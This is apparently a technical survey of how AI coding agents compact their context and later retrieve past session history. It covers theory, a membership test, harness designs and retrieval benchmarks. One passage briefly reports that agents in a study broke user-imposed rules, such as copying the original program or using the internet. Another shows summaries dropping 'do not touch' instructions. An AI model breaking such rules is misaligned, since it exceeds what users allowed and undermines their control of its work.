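The central theorem of Tirmazi and colleagues is that the generation game and one-way communication are the same problem. In the communication problem, Alice is the model call that writes the summary, and her data is the history. Bob is the later model call, which has the summary and the question.

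The proof is mostly relabelling. Any compaction method in the generation game has one procedure that turns the history into a message of at most B bits and another that turns the message and a question into an answer. A one-way protocol has the same two procedures, so Alice and Bob can use any compaction method as a protocol, and vice versa, with exactly the same errors on every input. If the procedures involve chance, the errors match for each outcome of the random choices and therefore on average. The smallest budget that keeps errors below a given rate is thus the length of the shortest message that does so.

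Harness designers can use results that mathematicians have proved. Suppose an agent has recorded a project's dependencies, and the user later asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could consist of any single package, so the summary must identify every dependency exactly. Tirmazi and colleagues show that this takes roughly as much space as storing the names.

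Such a minimum applies to every summarizer, including future models, because it concerns the information in the message and not the writer's skill. However, the theory may show that a short message exists without showing that a language model could write or read it.

The theorem can also be used to compare the two games. Suppose a project has 1,024 files and the question will be which ones the agent opened. Ten bits are enough to name each file. A generated message can mark each file yes or no in a fixed order, which takes 1,024 bits. A selection method has to keep the names of the opened files, which takes 10,240 bits if the agent opened all of them.

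A selection method can't keep only some of the names and use that choice to identify the rest. There are exactly as many possible choices as possible sets of opened files, so if every set needs its own choice, one set must be represented by all 1,024 names. Only a session that opened every file contains all those names. With n possible items, selection therefore needs log₂ n times the budget, a factor of 10 here and 20 for a million items.

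This example allows no errors and assumes that the writer and the reader of the message both have the full file list. It is still an open problem which everyday questions show a similar gap.

### Was this item in the session?

Set membership is a useful test because the minimum space it requires is known. Suppose a session contained 15,000 items, and the user later names an item and asks whether it was among them. A Bloom filter is a compact record that can answer only this question.

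The filter starts as a row of m bits, all 0. It uses several hash functions, fixed formulas that each turn a piece of text into a position in the row. To record an item, a program computes its positions and sets those bits to 1. To check an item, the program computes the positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the item was definitely not in the session. If all of them are 1, it probably was, but other items may have set those bits.

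For n items and a false-positive rate p, the filter needs

m = −n ln p / (ln 2)² bits.

For 15,000 items and a false-positive rate of 1%, a Bloom filter needs 15,000 × 4.605 / 0.480, or about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes). That is fewer than ten bits per item, however long the items are. The filter works best with seven hash functions. Any method that never misses a recorded item needs at least about 100,000 bits to guarantee the same rate, so the Bloom filter is within a factor of 1.5 of the smallest possible size.

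### The test of Anthropic's endpoint

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the company's compaction service for developers, which automatically summarizes a conversation once it passes a token threshold. The default threshold is 150,000 tokens and the minimum is 50,000, according to AWS's *Compaction*, which documents the same feature on Amazon's cloud. Developers can also replace the standard summary prompt with their own.

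Tirmazi and colleagues tested the service with Claude Opus 4.8. They placed 15,000 web addresses from a public dataset of malicious URLs in a conversation, about 500,000 tokens, and set the threshold to the minimum. They told the model in the prompt that the summary would be used only to answer membership questions, that the original messages would be gone, and that it could use whatever representation worked best. They then asked the model 200 yes-or-no questions, each in a separate request with only the summary. Half the questions were about addresses in the conversation and half about others from the same dataset. They did this three times with different addresses and questions, and ran a control in which the full list stayed in the model's input.

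| Run | Size of the record | Recorded addresses missed | Other addresses accepted | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 14,300 bits | 97% | 4% | 50.5% |
| Second summary | 13,600 bits | 79% | 28% | 53.5% |
| Third summary | 14,800 bits | 63% | 48% | 55.5% |
| Control, full list | 7,280,000 bits | 4% | 0% | 2% |

With the summaries, the model did no better than if it had always answered "no", which would be wrong 50% of the time. The model could do the task when it was given the list, as the control showed. A Bloom filter the same size as the summaries would get about a third of the questions wrong, and the theoretical minimum at that size is about a quarter.

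The summaries were only about 1,800 characters long. In each one, Opus 4.8 wrote that it could not store the whole set, then described the kinds of addresses in it, such as fake PayPal pages, genealogy sites and pages about hockey in Montreal. It also gave advice on how to guess. In the third summary, it recommended answering "yes" for several broad types of address, which may explain why that run accepted so many wrong ones. The summaries did not even record the exact size of the set, which takes five digits. One gave it as "8,000+" and the others as "10,000+".

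Copying addresses verbatim into the summary would not have helped. The addresses average about 61 characters, so an 1,800-character summary has room for about 29 of the 15,000. Beating chance by a useful margin would have required a much longer summary or something like a Bloom filter. A Bloom filter relies on hash functions, which a language model can't easily compute by reading. Tirmazi and colleagues suggest a separate tool that maintains the filter outside the context.

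The comparison slightly favours the filter because it counts each character of the summary as eight bits, while a filter written out as ordinary text holds only about six bits per character. Correcting for this would raise the filter's error from about 32% to 35%, still far better than chance.

The yes-or-no format also means the test measures accuracy, not faithfulness. In a real session, a model with one of these summaries could faithfully reply that its notes don't show whether the address was on the list, but the test didn't allow that answer.

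### How much of coding is like a long list?

A long list of unrelated strings, such as addresses, is close to the worst material for a summary. Every entry matters equally, a reader can't infer one entry from the others, and an almost correct entry is wrong. Most of a coding session is easier to condense, because ten readings of the same file overlap heavily and the next question is much more likely to concern the current bug than a random line from the session's second hour.

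Compression first discards exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions to general rules, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). In code, these could be a timeout value or the one input that crashes a parser. A summary can also fail on questions that depend on nearly the whole history. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* cites an agent that used GPT-5 with compaction and scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark but 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input.

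Compaction did less harm in the study's own experiments. The researchers ran agents on long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch, and set the harness to compact at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, but its scores were similar. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were also similar across thresholds. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with more compaction, and its score on the research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. The study covered only a few tasks, with two runs for each setting, but the results for the newer models fit its explanation that agents recover most of what they need by rereading their own work.

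Rules are different, because they often exist only in the conversation. In one study, researchers extracted 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions and checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch.

The theory does not explain this loss, because "Do not change the refund code" takes up only one line, which fits in any practical budget. The researchers suggest that the summarizing model keeps what the agent needs to continue working, and the agent can continue without the rules, though not correctly. Their experiments support this, since summaries dropped rules even when the prompt explicitly asked for lasting constraints.

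### Repeated compaction

Tirmazi and colleagues analyse one compaction followed by one question, but a long session may have dozens of compactions. If the first summary lacks the information needed to answer a question, every later summary made from it will lack that information too, unless it comes up again in the session. A single compaction is therefore the best case for the agent, but the theory doesn't predict how quickly the losses grow with further compactions.

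Few studies have measured this either, and *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) cites surveys that list repeated compaction as a research gap.

In the program-rebuilding task from the October experiments in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the user's first message forbade copying the original, using the internet or submitting work that was not original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of the increase may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models dropped more rules than Claude Opus 4.6 and also compacted more often. But losses also build up across summaries, because once one summary omits a rule, the next has nothing to copy it from.

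In the study's runs, agents that broke the rules began breaking them before the first compaction. The study did not find that lost rules led to cheating.

The theory also assumes that the question doesn't depend on the summary. In an agent session it often does, because the model decides what to do next after reading the summary. Tirmazi and colleagues leave this case open as well.

### Reopening the log after the question arrives

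The minimum budgets hold only if the model must answer from the summary alone. Letting the model search the stored session log is like letting Bob ask Alice for more information after he has seen the question, instead of limiting him to her one message.

A standard problem called Index shows how much less has to be sent when the receiver can first ask for what he needs. Alice holds n bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. If only Alice may send a message and Bob must never be wrong, she has to send all n bits, because she doesn't know which one he needs. If Bob may go first, he sends the position, which takes about log₂ n bits, and Alice replies with one bit. For 15,000 pass/fail test results, that is a total of 15 bits instead of 15,000.

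The summary then only needs to contain enough for the model to find the answer in the stored conversation log, which can be as large as the disk allows. The membership test, which is hard with only a summary, becomes trivial. Each question included the exact address, so a plain text search of the log would have been enough to answer all 200 correctly.

Bob's advantage in Index depends on knowing the position he needs, but a model searching a session log often doesn't know where to look. If the user asks why the agent rejected whole cents in the payment session, the relevant message may mention only a report that would have broken. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) notes that exact-match search works only if the agent already knows the words it is looking for, so it is of little use for a question such as which design decisions the agent has made so far. Their system attaches to each summary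 the identifiers of the messages it replaced, so the agent can go from a vague line in the summary to the original text. The system guarantees that every message remains retrievable, but the agent may still not retrieve the one it needs.

KVMem, by Chai and colleagues, stores the internal values that the model computed when it first read each part of the history. At every step, it ranks the stored parts by their relevance to the current input and loads the best matches. It therefore selects what to load after the question is known, and the model doesn't have to think of a search term. On long software tasks with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, success rose from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4% with KVMem. The ranking can still miss a part the model needs, and the method requires control over the software that runs the model, which a harness that calls a commercial model over the internet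 doesn't have.

Simply making the log available may change little. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* also tested having the harness save the full history to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. This did no better than ordinary summaries on any of the benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Agents may have had little reason to consult the old conversation, since the project's files already held most of what they needed.

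The rules were the main thing missing from the files, and a lost rule is the hardest thing to search for because nothing prompts the search. When a user asks about an old test result, the model can tell that it needs the log. But an agent that has lost the instruction to leave the refund code alone sees a file it could edit and has no reason to look for a rule against editing it.

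## How does a model search and read its own past session?

A model can recover text that has left its visible context through a retrieval cycle of seven steps:

1. The harness stores the original text outside the visible context, usually in a file.
2. It leaves a pointer in the visible context, such as a file path or the identifier of a message.
3. The model finds that it needs a detail its input doesn't contain.
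4. It writes a query, which goes to the harness as an ordinary tool call.
5. The harness runs the search and returns the matching lines.
6. The model opens the text around the most promising match.
7. It uses what it has read to edit code, run another command or answer the user.

Offloading means storing the text and leaving a pointer to it. Harnesses do this automatically for single tool results and whole conversations, but searching the stored text depends on the model.

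### Text search, position and meaning

The simplest tool is text search. The standard command-line program for it is grep, which prints every line of a file that contains a given string or matches a pattern. It needs no preparation and never misses an exact match. But if the log has "ValueError" and the model searches for "exception", grep finds nothing.

A model that knows roughly where something is can read by position instead. The `tail` program prints the last lines of a file, and a file-reading tool that accepts a line range can print, for example, lines 400 to 440.

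Vector search looks for similar meaning. A separate model turns each stored passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar lists. The harness does the same with the query and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a query q and a passage d is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

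The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. In the payment session, a vector search for "why not whole cents?" could find the message about the report that would have broken, even if that message never mentions cents. Vector search is worse at picking one test run out of a dozen, because nearly identical outputs have nearly identical vectors. Researchers have measured how often each method leads to a right answer.

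### Finding the error from command 12

Suppose the harness compacts the payment session after command 60 under Pi's rule, so a summary replaces commands 1 to 52. The user then mentions a customer who paid one cent too little and asks whether the same fault caused it. The summary gives rounding as the cause of the failure but leaves out the amounts, which command 12 printed when it ran the test on the unrepaired code. Running the test again won't print them, because the code now works.

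The figures in this example are illustrative. The harness has saved the log as plain text and put its path in the summary, and each result of 2,500 tokens runs to about 200 lines. The model searches for the type of error:

```
grep -n "AssertionError" session.log

2341: E   AssertionError: assert 107.49 == 107.50
4563: E   AssertionError: assert 107.49 == 107.50
6118: E   AssertionError: assert 107.51 == 107.50
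```

These lines don't show which commands printed them or which code was in place at the time. The model opens lines 2,310 to 2,354 and finds the header of command 12, the name of the test and the order the test used. It can now tell the user that the test also came out one cent short, with the original output as evidence. If it had relied on the third match, it would have reported a one-cent error in the other direction, which came from a failed repair.

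| What the model loads | Tokens added to the visible context |
|---|---|
| The two tool calls, the matching lines and 45 lines around the first match | 750 |
| The whole result of command 12 | 2,500 |
| The results of all 60 commands | 150,000 |

Searching the log is better than reloading all of it, which would fill the window again. The advantage over reloading a single result is smaller than it looks in the table. Suppose the harness had kept each result in its own file, so that the model could open the result of command 12 in one call. Searching takes two calls, and the model rereads its visible context on each one. If that context holds 30,000 tokens and cached tokens cost a sixth of the full price, the extra call costs as much as 5,000 full-price tokens. The passage returned by the search is shorter than the full result, which saves 1,750 tokens when the model first reads it and the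 equivalent of about 290 on each later call. The search is therefore cheaper only if the session continues for at least 12 more calls.

GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* notes that a concise tool response can lead its Copilot agent to make additional calls if the response omits something the agent needs. A harness may therefore do better to return a moderately long result in full.

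### Cursor's file-based design

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. *Dynamic context discovery* (Katz, January 2026) describes how its harness gives the model few details up front and lets it look up the rest, mostly in files. It lists five kinds of material that Cursor treats this way, three of which are part of a session's record.

The first is long tool results. Cursor can keep the output of its own tools short, but not the output of shell commands or outside services. Many agents truncate these results, which may remove the part the model needs. Cursor instead writes the full output to a file, and the model calls `tail` to see the end and reads more if necessary. Starting at the end suits test output because many test programs list failures last. Katz reports that saving output to files led to fewer unnecessary summaries at the context limit, but gives no figure.

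Cursor also keeps the chat history as a file. When the context window fills up, or when the user asks for a summary, the harness starts a fresh context with the summary and a reference to the history file. The model can then search the file for details that the summary omits. According to Katz, this works only if the agent knows it needs those details.

Terminal sessions are the third part of the record. When a user starts a server in the editor's terminal, its output doesn't appear in a log of the model's tool calls. Users previously had to copy this output into the conversation. Cursor now saves it to files, so a user can ask "why did my command fail?" and the model can search for the relevant lines.

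The other two kinds, skills and tool descriptions, are standing material that the model may need during a task. Skills are files of instructions for particular jobs. Their names and descriptions can go into the system prompt, and the model finds the full text with grep or Cursor's semantic search. Tool descriptions come from servers that use MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to outside services. A user may have several servers, each with many tools, and most of the tools go unused in any one session. Cursor puts the descriptions in a folder for each server and gives the model little more than the tools' names at the start.

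The design's best-known result comes from moving tool descriptions into files. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product in live use, Katz found that this change cut total agent tokens by 46.9% in runs that called an MCP tool. The reduction was statistically significant but varied greatly with the number of servers installed. It concerns the tokens used to load tool descriptions, so it isn't evidence of how well the model searches its history. Katz gives no measurement for the history files. The nearest evidence is the experiment in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, where adding the location of a saved history to the summary brought no improvement.

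Cursor chose files partly because they work with ordinary tools. Its engineers considered a search index for tool descriptions but preferred folders, which let the model see all of a server's tools together and filter them with standard programs. Katz leaves open whether files will remain the interface in the long run.

### What a log file looks like

VT Code, an open-source coding agent, copied Cursor's approach to chat history, and its documentation shows the file layout. According to VT Code's *Module history_files*, the harness writes the full conversation to a file whenever it summarizes, puts a reference to that file in the summary, and gives the model a tool named unified_search for looking up details. The name of each file contains the session and the turn, so a session that compacts at two different turns leaves two files. A newer part of the program, which VT Code's *Crate vtcode_session_store*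 documents, gives each session its own directory:

```
.vtcode/history/session_{id}_{turn}.jsonl   full conversation, saved at each summary

.vtcode/sessions/<session_id>/
    events.jsonl       every event, in order
    manifest.json      details of the session, and counters
    index/turns.json   where each turn begins in events.jsonl
    derived/           other views, which the program can rebuild
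```

events.jsonl is append-only, so the program adds records at the end and never changes earlier ones. The index gives each turn's position in bytes, so a program can jump to turn 12 without reading the first eleven. VT Code includes a routine that moves records from its older, overlapping history stores into the new one.

The newer store serves a narrower purpose than the history files. VT Code keeps the live conversation in memory and never reloads it from disk into the context. VT Code's documentation lists four reasons for reading the store: undoing work, compaction, analytics and learning from past sessions. The list does not include searches by the model during a session.

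Both the old and the new files are in JSONL format, which puts one record on each line. Claude Code uses the same format. The record below has field names from the community notes *Claude Code Transcript Format*, with invented contents and some fields left out:

```
{"type":"user", "uuid":"b7e2", "parentUuid":"a3f9", "timestamp":"2026-11-03T10:14:22Z",
 "message":{"content":[{"type":"tool_result", "tool_use_id":"call_12", "is_error":true,
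 "content":"...test_payment_total\nE   AssertionError: assert 107.49 == 107.50\n..."}]}}
```

The record is shown here on several lines for legibility, but it takes up only one line in the file, with the line breaks in the test output stored as the characters \n. Because grep prints whole lines, a search for "AssertionError" returns all 2,500 tokens of the result, along with the full result of every other failed run. To get less output, the model has to make grep print only the characters around the match, or use a program such as jq to extract parts of the JSON record. If the model reads the file by line number, the line after a match is the next record in the log rather than the next line of test output.

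The record's type is "user", although it holds a tool result. According to the notes, this type covers both the user's own messages and tool results, and the summary that opens a new stretch after compaction also takes the form of a user message. A search of all "user" records therefore returns the user's instructions together with test output and text that a model wrote. The model has to tell these apart to find what the user asked for.

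### Managed Agents and the session log

Files on the user's machine work well for a program that runs there, but Anthropic's Managed Agents, introduced in April 2026, runs agents on Anthropic's servers. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes three parts of the service: a session, which is an append-only log of everything that happened; a harness; and a sandbox, where the model runs code and edits files. In the first version, all three shared one container, an isolated environment on a server, so the session was lost if the container failed. The service now keeps the log separate from the other two parts.

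The harness now writes each event to the log as it works. If it crashes, a new harness can start, fetch the log and continue from the last event. Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists the event types, which include user messages, agent messages, tool calls, tool results and a marker for each compaction. Each event has a time stamp. In the payment session, the compaction marker would come after command 60, and the output of command 12 would still be in its original place earlier in the log. Developers who use the service can list a session's full history. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a whole run can be reconstructed from its log.

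The design is meant to make discarded text recoverable. The getEvents() function returns slices of the log by position. Anthropic gives three uses: continuing from where the last reading stopped, going back a few events to see what led up to a moment, and rereading the context before an action. Retrieving the error from command 12 without knowing its position would require locating it first, or fetching a longer stretch of the log and searching through it.

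In Anthropic's description, the log is read by the "brain", which is Claude together with its harness. Either the model or the harness's code may choose which slice to read. The harness can also transform the events before passing them to the model, for instance to reorganise them or make better use of the prompt cache. Anthropic guarantees that the log is durable and available, and leaves everything else to the harness. The model may therefore read the original record, a rearranged version or a shortened one, while the log itself stays the same.

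Anthropic reports that after the separation, the median wait for the model's first token fell by roughly 60% and the slowest 5% of waits shortened by over 90%. The gain came from starting the model before a container was ready. Like Cursor's 46.9%, these figures don't measure retrieval.

### Can Claude Code and Codex reread a compacted session?

Claude Code saves every session to a JSONL transcript on the user's machine, including the messages that a compaction later summarizes. According to Anthropic's guide to the context window, the model receives the summary after a compaction, and Claude Code also rereads up to five files, choosing the most recently modified of those the model has read or edited. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the model gets only its path. The model needs the current versions of these files to continue editing, but it can't use them to see what the payment module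 looked like at command 5.

The guide doesn't mention a pointer to the transcript, but there is good unofficial evidence of one. claude-code-inspect's *Four-Layer Compression*, an independent reading of the program's code, reproduces the function that wraps the summary in a message. If the function receives a transcript path, it adds the line "If you need specific details from before compaction, read the full transcript at", followed by the path. A published add-on, skills.sh's *Post-Compaction Context Recovery*, relies on this line. It tells Claude Code to take the path from the summary and have a subagent read the transcript. This keeps the raw text out of the main context, but the main model then reads only the subagent's report.

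*Claude Desktop saves full uncompacted conversations to /mnt/transcripts/*, a bug report by gugosf114, describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's desktop application and complains that it is undocumented. After several compactions in March 2026, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for passages from earlier in the conversation, expecting only fragments. The model opened a stored transcript of 9,124 lines containing the user's messages, its own responses and its tool calls. The file was 878 kilobytes, or roughly 220,000 tokens at four characters per token, so loading all of it would have exceeded a 200,000-token window. The report shows that a model can retrieve old text after compaction when a user asks for it directly, which is the easiest case.

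A recent change to Claude Code makes rereading files more dependable. When the model reread a file, the file tool used to return only a short notice if the file hadn't changed since the last reading. This notice was useless if the earlier reading had since left the visible context. Anthropic (2026) removed the notice on November 3, and the tool now returns the file's contents.

A model doesn't need to search its past session for rules that the user has saved in the right file. Anthropic advises users to put any rule that must survive compaction in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions in the project's main directory, because Claude Code reloads it afterwards. An instruction to leave the refund code alone would then come back in the user's own words. Instructions in subdirectories, or ones that apply only to certain files, are summarized with the rest of the conversation and reloaded only when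 the model next accesses a file that triggers them.

There is less evidence that Codex gives the model this access. Codex also stores each session in a JSONL file, called a rollout, and can search stored sessions. *Codex CLI Session History* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this search as a query to a local database that returns matching sessions with short excerpts. The user can then resume one of them. This helps a person find an old session, which is different from giving the model a tool it can call in the middle of a repair. OpenAI's *Memories* page, which covers what Codex retains from earlier sessions, doesn't describe how the model could reread the original text of a compacted session. The model can run shell commands, so it could presumably search the rollout if it had the file's path and permission to read it.

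### What reaches a new session

Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window (Anthropic, *How Claude remembers your project*). Several kinds of text can bring earlier work into that window, and they differ in how closely they match the original record.

| What carries over | Who or what wrote it | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| A resumed session without compaction | The harness, as the session ran | The original record |
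| A resumed session with compaction | A model (the summary) and the harness (later messages) | An account of the early part and the original record of the rest |
| A past session that the model opens with a tool | The harness, as the session ran | The original record |
| Progress notes | The working model | An account |
| Git history | Git, with messages from the agent or the user | The original changes to the files, with an account of each |
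| Memory files | One or more models, usually after the session | An account, or an account of other accounts |

**Resumed sessions.** When a user resumes a session, Claude Code restores its messages, tool calls and tool results. If the session has been compacted, Claude Code loads the latest summary, the messages that compaction did not summarize and everything since. Anthropic specifies that the summarized messages are not reloaded. If a user reopens the payment session the next morning, the model has only the summary of command 12's output, although the transcript may still contain the output itself.

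Compaction can happen while the user is away. Since October 30, 2026, Claude Code's VS Code and desktop versions have summarized conversations of over 200,000 tokens that the user leaves idle. Anthropic explains that the harness uses the summary for the next message if the prompt cache has expired by then. This avoids processing the whole conversation again, but it replaces the original record with a summary.

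Restoring a conversation also doesn't restore the state of the machine. Claude Code doesn't rerun a tool call that a crash interrupted, and it adds a note about background work that never finished. Test output in a resumed session accurately records the earlier run, but the code may have changed since.

Claude Code and Codex also let users branch a session, which copies its history into a new session and leaves the original unchanged. Each attempt then has its own record. Anthropic warns that if a user instead resumes the same Claude Code session in two terminals, the messages from both are interleaved in one transcript. Anyone who reads it later has to work out which command belonged to which line of work.

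A script can question an old session by resuming it with a new prompt. If the script asks "did you run the full test suite?", the model would generate a new answer based on whatever the resumed session loads. That answer is the model's account of what happened, even though the original record is stored in a file.

When a user returns to a long conversation after a break, Claude Code may offer to start a new one instead. Anthropic writes in its guide that the user can still refer to the earlier work if that option states that Claude can look up the old conversation. The guide doesn't describe how the lookup works.

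The agent framework Agno documents such a mechanism more fully in *Improve session recall accuracy* (2026). The model first calls a function that returns short previews of recent sessions, 20 by default, and then calls a second function that fetches the full conversation from the session it selects. This saves context in the same way as the search for command 12, but with whole sessions instead of lines. The model reads the original conversation in the second step, but it chooses which conversation to open based on the previews.

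A model can search a past session only if the transcript still exists, and Claude Code deletes transcripts after a configurable period. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation for a tool that collects data from these files, reports that 330 of the 345 sessions in a prompt history had no surviving transcript. In 12 of 41 session directories, the main transcript was missing but the subagents' files remained. A summary or memory can therefore remain after its source transcript is deleted, and then nobody can check it against the original.

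**Progress notes and git history.** A model can keep notes as it works instead of relying on the transcript. Anthropic calls this structured note-taking. The agent writes to storage outside its context so that it can follow its progress across tasks and sessions. VT Code uses a fixed format for these notes, a ledger that lists milestones with their statuses and survives compaction. A note from the payment session might read: "Switched payment.py to Decimal. Whole cents would break an existing report. Next: run the full suite." The next session can use this short note to see where to start, but it contains only what the model thought worth recording, in the model's words.

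Git, the program that most software projects use to track versions, supplies part of the original record. Each commit stores a state of the files and a message about it. A model in a new session can compare two commits to see exactly how line 42 changed, without relying on the note about Decimal. The commit message, like the note, is an account of the change, and a model may have written it. Git also lacks much of what a session log contains. It has no test output unless someone commits it, and no record of attempts that the agent reverted before committing. The model can use the notes to understand a change and git to confirm it, but it needs the log or a new test run to confirm that the tests passed.

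**Memory files** hold material that a model has distilled from past sessions for use in future ones. Codex has an elaborate version, off by default, which *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026) describes. Once a session has been idle for six hours, and if it is no more than 30 days old, a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, reads the rollout and writes a detailed summary and a short recap. When enough summaries have accumulated, another agent merges them into MEMORY.md and memory_summary.md.

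*Memory Lifecycle Management* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the harness inserts the second file, an overview, into the model's instructions at the start of each new session, up to a limit of 5,000 tokens. The first file is a handbook that the model can search with grep. *Memory Writing Agent* reproduces the merging agent's prompt, which includes an instruction to add pointers from the handbook to especially relevant recaps of individual sessions. A model in a new session can therefore search these files much as it would search the log, moving from the overview to a handbook entry to a recap. But a model wrote the text at each level, and the recap is one rewrite away from the rollout while the overview is two. Codex instructs the model to cite the files and lines it relied on, which helps a reader trace a claim back to a memory file.

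Claude Code keeps the user's instructions separate from the model's notes. The user writes the instructions in CLAUDE.md, while Claude writes notes in auto memory based on the user's corrections and preferences. OpenAI similarly advises teams using Codex to keep required rules in AGENTS.md or the project's documentation and to treat memories only as an aid to recall. This distinction matters in the payment session, where the user asked the model to leave the refund code alone "for now". If a memory file recorded that request as a general preference, it would restrict every later session on the project.

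Notes that pile up over many sessions come to contain duplicates and contradictions. *Claude Managed Agents* reports that Anthropic added a feature called Dreaming to Managed Agents on May 6, 2026, to clean them up. Vectorize's *Claude Code Memory* quotes Anthropic's description, in which the model reads the existing memory together with past session transcripts and writes a new, reorganised version. The merging agent in Codex's second stage works from summaries, whereas a model that also has the transcripts can check a doubtful note against the original before deciding which of two contradictory entries to keep. The next session still receives a model's account of earlier sessions.

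## How does the way history is delivered change the accuracy of answers?

Storing the full history doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model still has to find the relevant passage and use it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 give the model the same history in different ways. They score final answers or completed tasks, so they measure accuracy rather than faithfulness.

### Text search and vector search over 116 questions

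*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long-running conversations between a user and an assistant. Each question came with a history of 39 to 66 sessions, most of them irrelevant. Some questions asked for one fact the user had mentioned. Others asked how much time had passed between two events or required the model to combine information from several sessions.

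The agents searched with either grep or vector search. With inline delivery, the harness put the results in the model's context. With file-based delivery, it wrote them to a file that the model had to open or search. Each of five models ran in Chronos, a harness the researchers had built, and in its provider's own harness. GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong.

| Model and harness | Text search, inline | Text search, file | Vector search, inline | Vector search, file |
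|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7% | 68.1% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Chronos | 83.6% | 83.6% | 76.7% | 81.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 55.2% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7% | 87.1% | 81.9% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1% | 55.2% | 75.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 91.4% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 76.7% |
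| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 86.2% | 85.3% | 62.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 87.1% | 68.1% | 67.2% | 74.1% |
| Average | 83.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.4% |

With inline delivery, text search beat vector search in all ten rows, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. Sen and colleagues suggest this is because the answers often depend on an exact date, number or phrase that appears word for word in the history.

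File-based delivery eliminated text search's lead over vector search. The average accuracy of text search fell by 11 points, to the same level as vector search, whose average barely changed. Text search lost an average of 16.9 points in the providers' harnesses and 5.7 in Chronos.

Accuracy fell most for GPT-5.4 in Codex, from 93.1% (108 right answers) to 55.2% (64). In Chronos, the same model lost only 2.6 points, so it can evidently work with result files. The problem seems to lie in how the model and Codex together handled the extra step of reading them. Sen and colleagues note that the model has to find the file, open it and use its contents, but they didn't trace which step failed.

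Cursor's file-based design saves tokens by keeping long results out of the context, but the model can then answer without having read them. Any resulting loss of accuracy wouldn't show up in the token savings.

### How reliable are these numbers?

With only 116 questions, chance matters. The 95% margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6's 76.7% in Claude Code is

1.96 × √(0.767 × 0.233 / 116) = 0.077,

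or about 8 points either way. In Chronos, the same model scored 93.1% with the same kind of search. The difference of 16.4 points has a margin of about 9, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain it. The lead of text search over vector search in Claude Code was only 1.7 points, which is two questions.

The two harnesses also helped the model in different ways. Chronos adapts its instructions to the category of the question, such as whether it concerns dates or the user's preferences. It also puts the 15 best vector-search results into the context before the model's first search. It did this even in the text-search condition, so that condition did not test text search alone. The providers' harnesses received a search strategy generated for each question, but the paper mentions no preloaded results for them.

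A second experiment varied the amount of irrelevant history. The researchers kept the sessions that contained the answer and added others to reach a total of 5, 10, 20 or 30, or used the whole history. Adding history reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Across nine pairs of model and harness, average accuracy with vector search fell from 81.5% with 5 sessions to 79.0% with the full history.

This experiment also casts doubt on the first one. Its condition with the full history and inline delivery appears to match the first experiment's, yet some scores are very different. With text search in Claude Code, Opus 4.6 scored 76.7% in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second, while Haiku 4.5 scored 55.2% and then 81.9%. The paper doesn't explain the differences. In the second set of scores, Opus 4.6 did slightly better in Claude Code than in Chronos, and vector search beat text search in five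 of the nine pairs.

The text-search figures in the second experiment have another problem. The scores of Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Chronos all change by exactly the same amounts from one history size to the next: +0.4, +0.8, −5.2 and +4.4 points. Separate runs of three models would almost never produce this pattern, and a change of 0.4 points is equivalent to less than half a question.

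The study is therefore weak evidence that one harness or one kind of search is better than another. The most convincing result is the drop for GPT-5.4 in Codex, because it is larger than any of the unexplained discrepancies, but the paper reports no repeated runs of it.

GPT-4o graded the answers and may have misjudged some, which adds some uncertainty. The conversations also differ from a coding session. A user may mention a birthday once in a year of conversations, whereas the payment session contains a dozen outputs of the same test from different versions of the code. Text search would find all of them, but the model would still have to work out which one answers the question. Sen and colleagues limit their conclusion to questions about conversations and say results may differ for code.

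### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and what it learns on one level helps on the next. If a person typically needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, capped at 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, so forgetting what it has already tried can lower its score sharply by making it repeat actions.

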